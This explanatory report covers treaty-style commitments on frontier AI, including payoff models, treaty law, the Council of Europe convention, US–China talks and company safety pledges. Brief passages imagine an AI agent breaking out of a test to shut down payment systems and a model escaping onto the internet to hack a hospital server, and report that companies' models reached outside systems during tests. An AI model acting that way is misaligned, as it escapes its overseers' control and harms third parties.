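# Treaty-style commitments on AI development: enforcement, liability and expiry

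## What a treaty-style commitment is and what it can contain

A treaty-style commitment is a promise about conduct that two or more parties exchange when no higher authority governs them all. Arms-control treaties between rival powers are a familiar example. In artificial intelligence (AI), such promises concern how states and companies develop and deploy their systems, especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The promise may take the form of a treaty, a contract or a signed political pledge. Whatever its form, each party may want everyone to keep the promise and still gain by being the only one to break it.

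### Why parties break a promise they all want

In this example, two developers of frontier models, A and B, can each race or go slowly enough to leave time for safety research. The illustrative numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

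If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits it, as is usual, to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation after the Second World War.

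The argument depends on the payoffs, and some researchers dispute them for AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, lowers everyone's expected payoff in the table by 2. A lone racer then gets 2 and the other side −2, and if both race, each gets −1. A developer whose rival goes slowly now prefers to go slowly too (3 against 2), while a developer whose rival races still prefers to race (−1 against −2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium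 looks limited at present, since it depends on how much governments fear losing control. A treaty for this trust game mainly has to reassure each party that the other is going slowly, whereas a treaty for the prisoner's dilemma also has to give each party a reason not to exploit the other's restraint.

A penalty can supply that reason. Let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating and F the penalty that follows. Cheating on a compliant partner then brings 4 − pF on average, against 3 for compliance. So compliance pays when

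p × F > 4 − 3 = 1,

that is, when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. With a one-in-five chance of detection the penalty has to be above 5; with a one-in-two chance, anything above 2 will do. Where no court can impose a fine, the simplest penalty is that the other side starts racing as well. If it does so in time, a detected cheat gets 1 in place of 4, a loss of 3, and the chance of detection has to exceed one in three.

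Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. The payoffs, again illustrative, are 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a successful cheat, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for the country left behind. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. This is a modest requirement, but monitoring at that level only deters cheating, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. By Gan's estimate, the necessary monitoring costs each side about 0.86 at the start. That cost rises because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the outset would need only 5.7 months two years later,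 so inspectors have to find it sooner. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

### Repetition, and the problem of the last round

Governments and companies usually deal with each other more than once, which makes retaliation possible. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation without central authority. Suppose the game above repeats every year with no known end, and each party follows a simple rule: go slowly as long as the other does, and race forever once the other has raced. Let d be the value a party puts on next year's payoff as a share of this year's. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Breaking it brings 4 this year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

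3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3.

A party that values the next round at least one third as much as the present one therefore keeps its commitment. A milder strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With these payoffs, its threshold is also one third.

The share d reflects both the developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a developer discounts next year by only a tenth but sees a 70% chance that a breakthrough will settle the contest before then, its d is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and it cheats.

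Shorter rounds help because a firm that cheats then gains from racing alone for less time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the limiting case, in which two AI firms observe each other continuously and can change speed at any moment. If their models get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low enough for a threat to race forever to be credible, the threat sustains a permanent slowdown if and only if each firm does at least as well by slowing down as by racing at every level of capability. If firms can hide a new internal model until its release, cheating again gives them some head start. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown then lasts only if the delay between development and release stays below a critical length.

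The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only if nobody knows which round is the last. Axelrod (2000) attributes cooperation among egoists to the "shadow of the future", which a fixed end date removes. In the last year of a ten-year agreement, neither party can retaliate later, so both race. Both can foresee this in year nine, and because the race in year ten will happen whatever they do, the threat of it does not stop them from racing in year nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments do not calculate so strictly, and a fixed-term agreement may be renewed, so the parties cannot be sure which year is the last. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a weaker form of the effect, in which developers who are confident that a limit will lapse can spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

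### Treaty, political commitment, contract, pledge

The legal form of a promise determines whom it binds and who can enforce it. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal advisory committee of the Organization of American States, defines an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. An agreement governed by international law is a treaty, one governed by national law is a contract (though some contracts choose a non-state body of rules), and one that no law makes binding is a political commitment. A unilateral pledge is not an agreement, because nobody promises anything in return.

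| Form | Whom it can bind | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations | The other parties; a court or tribunal if the parties have accepted one |
| Political commitment | Nobody in law, though states, companies and others can all join | Nobody in law; participants can protest, retaliate or stop cooperating |
| Contract | Any company, person or state that enters into it | The other side, before a court or arbitrators |
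| Unilateral pledge | At most the party that makes it; some declarations by states do create legal duties | Usually nobody, apart from public pressure |

A document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty or a political commitment. Hollis lists words that point towards a treaty, such as "shall", "undertake" and "entry into force", and others that point towards a political commitment, such as "should", "intend" and "participants", but none is conclusive. Some states look at what the signatories intended and others at what the text and context objectively show, so two governments can sign the same document and disagree about whether it binds them. Hollis recommends stating the document's status in the text.

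Companies build most frontier AI models but are not parties to treaties, so a treaty limit on training reaches a company only through the law of the state that regulates it. If the legislature fails to pass that law, the state is still responsible, because the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a text by the UN's International Law Commission, rule out national law as an excuse. The Commission is now also drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented a definition that covers written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between states and international organisations. The drafters deliberately left out private entities, so a company's safety pledge to a government falls outside this definition, though it could fit Hollis's broader one.

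### Six clauses

An agreement on AI can settle six matters, whatever its legal form:

- Limits: what the parties may not do. For example, no party trains a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total in training measures a model's scale).
- Verification: how the parties check on one another. Inspectors might count the AI chips in every declared data centre.
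- Sanctions: what happens to a party that breaks the agreement. The others might stop selling it chips.
- Liability: who pays for harm. A developer might have to compensate people abroad whom its model injures.
- Rollback: which steps a party has to undo. A company might have to withdraw a model that it released in breach of the limit.
- Duration: when the agreement ends and how a party can leave. The limits might lapse after five years unless the parties renew them.

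A treaty's limits define what "going slowly" means in the payoff table. Negotiators often prefer to cap what goes into an activity (an input limit) rather than its result, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a cap on the size of new training runs, and notes that such a cap can either slow development or stop it.

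Verification raises the chance of detection, p. It can also make cheating less valuable because, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), checks make it harder for a defector to build a large lead. If early detection cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3.2, the gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.2. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating then falls from just over 5 to just over 1. If checks run in near-real time, a defector would have to complete some decisive action within perhaps a few hours.

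Sanctions set the penalty F, but F matters only if the other parties impose it, and they may hesitate when a sanction also hurts them. A snapback clause addresses this by automatically restoring lifted sanctions unless a vote blocks them. Liability also raises the cost of racing, but only for harm that a victim can prove and a defendant can afford to pay for. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, and channelling places all liability on one party, usually the operator.

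Rollback takes away what the cheat gained, though some steps in AI development are hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

The terms on duration determine whether the parties can predict the last round of their cooperation. A sunset clause ends an obligation on a set date or after a set event, and a withdrawal clause lets a single party leave, usually after a notice period. Finke adds the relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties have met some test, such as agreed progress in safety research. This leaves the end date open, but it leads to arguments over whether the parties have met the test.

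### The default rules for treaties

When a treaty lacks some of these clauses, international law supplies some of the missing rules. The main source is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which applies to written treaties between states and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States signed it in April 1970 but has never ratified it. President Nixon sent it to the Senate in 1971 (U.S. Senate document, 1971). Much of the convention still binds non-parties as customary law, including the core of its rules on breach and changed circumstances.

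Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice, which could be a long time for an agreement on AI. Finke proposes four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and signatories would want to respond before an outsider caught up. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Article 70 preserves rights and obligations that arose before the treaty ended or the party left, so a state cannot escape an existing debt for damage by leaving.

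Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run above the limit would surely qualify, but a late report probably would not. In a treaty between two states, the victim may suspend or end the treaty. With more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, the rule that best fits a race. Article 60 offers only release from the promise. In the payoff table, that release changes the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 and the cheat's from 4 to 1, the same penalty as in the repeated game.

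Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that the rule might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. However, negotiators who had discussed that danger could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

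The procedure for suspending or leaving a treaty on such grounds is slow. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If any party objects, they have another twelve months to find a solution. In Gan's example, a secret programme could catch up well within that time, so an AI agreement would need its own faster procedure, which Articles 60 and 65 allow.

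The law of state responsibility sets default rules for liability and rollback. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* require a state that breaks an obligation to restore the earlier situation, unless that is materially impossible or wholly disproportionate, and to pay for any damage that restoration does not repair. If a model had spread too widely to be recalled, the state would have to pay compensation instead of restoring the earlier situation.

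The same articles permit an injured state to take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing its own obligations towards the violator in order to induce it to comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer talks first, but it can immediately take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

In arbitration, the parties choose arbitrators to decide a dispute and accept the decision as binding. For disagreements about a breach or a withdrawal, the Vienna Convention provides only for conciliation, whose result is not binding, so states that want a binding ruling have to agree among themselves to seek one.

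## The Council of Europe convention and the US–China channel

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no AI treaty with each other, but in September 2026 their presidents made a political commitment to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

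### What the convention covers

The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. Article 3 excludes much of what an AI race would involve. The convention does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

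Under the research exemption, the convention would not normally cover a company training a very large model until the company made the model available. Article 25 still requires the parties to exchange information about significant risks, including risks that have come up in research.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will apply the obligations through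 its AI Act, which was already law.

Most articles oblige a state to "adopt or maintain" measures of some kind, so a state whose laws already suffice can comply without changing them. Article 16, one of the more specific, calls for a system to identify and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". It also requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the Council of Europe text comes to a limit, but a state may decide against a moratorium or ban.

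### Remedies, reports and disputes

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and the system wrongly rejects an applicant. Article 14 of the Council of Europe convention requires the state to ensure that the city documents the system, the applicant gets enough information to contest the decision, and an authority can hear a complaint. But the duty applies only "to the extent remedies are required by" the state's other international obligations, and only in a way that fits its legal system. Article 9 adds a general duty to ensure accountability for harm. The convention has no rule on who pays or how much, no strict liability, and no procedure for one state to claim compensation from another.

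Each state mainly monitors its own compliance. It must give one or more independent domestic bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference, made up of the parties' representatives, can recommend how to interpret the convention and help to settle disputes, but it has no power to inspect or punish. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the conference's findings and recommendations are meant to help ensure compliance.

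Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the convention to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, so neither can take the other to court without its consent. The convention has no end date. Any party can leave for any reason on about three months' notice, less than the four months Finke proposes for a frontier AI agreement. Tightening the convention would be harder than leaving it, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

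### Who has joined

The convention is not yet in force. As of October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

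China has not signed the Council of Europe convention and took no part in drafting it. Under Article 31, China can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force and with the consent of every party.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to a new dialogue, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva dialogue did not continue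 after the US administration changed.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

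The two governments described the outcome slightly differently. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far better than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese state news agency's bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" and put the next round "in November". China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report.

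Both governments left out details that matter more than these differences. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the announcement included no such threshold. Almost two months later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

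The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month after the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

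### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in setting up the channel, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

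Bessent revealed the main AI result in a television interview the day after the meeting. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two ways. In one answer, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, the promise covers only a "major military operation", which neither side should start unless a human takes part. A single drone strike on a target picked by an AI system would fall under the first version but might not fall under the second. "Involved" is also loose, since it could describe an officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be difficult to check,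 since inspectors can hardly watch another country's officers approve strikes.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Yonhap had interpreted that deadline as referring to the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent expected the meeting to advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, so the deadline was met only if the presidents' conversation counts. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two leaders did not move closer on regulation that day.

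### The six clauses compared

| Clause | Council of Europe convention | US–China understandings |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No cap on training; each state considers banning certain uses | Humans take part in military decisions, or in major ones; no cap on training |
| Verification | National oversight bodies and self-reporting; no inspections | Empty |
| Sanctions | Empty | Empty |
| Liability | Remedies under national law; no rule on who pays | Empty |
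| Rollback | Empty | Empty |
| Duration | No end date; about three months' notice to leave | No term or notice period; one deadline for the next exchange |

The default response to a material breach, suspension by the other parties, does little to make up for the convention's lack of sanctions. Suspension can work for an arms control treaty, because the other parties can start building weapons again. But the convention mostly protects people from their own authorities. If one state denied its citizens a legal remedy, another party, such as Japan, would gain nothing by denying one to its own citizens.

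The United States controls sales of advanced AI chips and could restrict them as a sanction against China. However, the announced terms do not make chip sales depend on China's conduct, and Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and export controls among the issues still to settle. Bessent told his interviewer that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but he reported few Chinese orders for it, so a threat to stop selling it might have little effect.

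In terms of the payoff table, neither agreement gives a developer much reason to slow down, because neither raises the chance of catching a secret training run or penalizes one.

### Whether the channel is worth having

Supporters of the channel mostly want it for crisis management and practical cooperation. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. For example, an American company's AI agent might break out of a test and start shutting down Chinese payment systems. A prompt warning from Washington could keep Beijing from retaliating. The scholar considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow steps such as incident communication and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Xiao (2026) likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety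 Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an attempt to make stability more durable.

Before the US–China talks began, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The agreed terms made public so far do not include that definition. The title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either". Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because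 he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The sceptics are right that the channel will not slow the race, but it could still prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. It may not work, because each government has a reason to keep quiet. An alert exposes a weakness in the sender's systems and perhaps a capability that the sender would rather hide. The two sides also have no public definition of an incident, so it is hard to accuse either of failing to report one.

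The channel also may not last. The dialogue's first session took place within the trade talks, and ABC News reported only a two-month extension of the trade truce at the September summit. If those talks collapse, the two governments may have to find another venue for their AI dialogue, as they did after Geneva.

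## Company pledges to governments

On 29 September 2026, days after Xi's state visit, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their frontier models and to let outsiders check the monitoring. The accord has fewer than 400 words and no legal force, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It is a political commitment, although Trump called it "morally binding".

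The industry largely wrote the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi, and circulated a draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed. The accord came amid calls from AI leaders to slow development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

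### Four layers of control

The fullest account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways".
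- An internal team: these employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor: an independent auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment of the controls.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

If a model under test gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital's server, the accord does not oblige anyone to tell the hospital, the government or the public. The company's controls should detect the intrusion, and the internal team should find out why the controls did not prevent it. The auditor should assess whether they now work, and the board committee should hear about all of this.

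The accord also does not cap the size or capability of a model. Each company decides how strict its own controls are, and the auditor only assesses whether they operate as intended. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

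The accord has no penalty for a breach, no body to impose one, no rule on compensation and no end date. Before the White House released the text, Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the text contains none. It says only that turning the four steps into law may make sense over time. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, but added that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing.

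The other signatories could not enforce the pledges well by retaliating. If Meta skipped its audit, Google could skip its own, but that would hardly hurt Meta. The government has little to withhold, because it promised the companies nothing in the text. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology.

American consumer law could be one way to enforce company pledges. It bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used that ban against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A company that announced an audit and never held one might face a similar case. But the FTC would struggle to prove a promise of "robust" controls false, because the term is so vague. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

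Opinions on the accord differ mainly over whether self-regulation is a reasonable first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though questions remain open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the AI race would reduce the risks.

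### The first deadlines

The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December 2026, after the task force met with the six companies, the White House published the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
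| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for these controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

Companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet its deadline without any audit taking place. The review by each company's board is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the board committee will review the company's "compliance with the Accord", so each company's own directors will make the first formal judgement of it.

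It is too early to judge compliance, because none of these deadlines has passed. Even full compliance may not change much, since the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The task force may also finish its main work before any auditor reports. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until around 12 February 2027. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

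Outsiders know even less about a separate voluntary arrangement that gives the US government early access to frontier models. Its terms were still unpublished in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to release them. Their letter, ARI (2026), argues that the secrecy weakens public accountability and disadvantages smaller developers. The public also cannot assess compliance without seeing the terms.

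### How companies kept earlier pledges

The accord follows similar promises to President Biden. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, a sunset clause tied to an event.

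*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades all 16 companies that made the commitments. It divides the eight commitments into specific indicators and scores each company on public evidence that it met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

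These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. The study therefore shows that, more than a year after the promise, the public could not tell whether 11 companies had protected their models.

Sixteen companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this is a stronger limit than anything in the White House accord, although each company sets its own thresholds.

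In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories met the February deadline. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and released one in August.

A company could also keep its promise to publish a framework while leaving out much of what an airline or a nuclear operator would consider normal. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

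The Seoul commitments provide no one to decide whether a company has broken them, so a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended without a ruling. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google replied that it was keeping them.

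### When a company rewrites its own promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, and to wait until they were adequate before resuming. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

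But Anthropic could change the policy without any outsider's approval. Its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral commitment to pause.

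Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

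The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular public risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency. But he told *TIME* the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

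Anthropic's argument matches the payoff table, in which a developer does better by racing if its rival races. Yet the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If it can drop the promise then, rivals and governments have little reason to rely on it in advance. Losing that reliance matters more if the race is a trust game, because a credible promise by one developer could then persuade others to slow down.

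Other companies have built the exception into the policy. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Stating the exception in advance is more candid than making a promise and later withdrawing it, but one careless competitor could be enough to lower the standard.

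### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, when companies put them on the European market. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act allows but subjects to extra duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this category.

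Under the safety chapter, a company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, much as in the Seoul commitments, but it also has to send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. If it changes the framework, it has to explain why and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. It also has to report serious incidents by set deadlines. An initial report is due within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In the case of the hacked hospital, the AI Office would be told about the intrusion.

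Signing the code changes how a company shows that it obeys the Act. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the code. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory that breaks the Act can still be fined, though the Commission can take its commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

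OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which Meta still has to obey in Europe. A year later, Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord.

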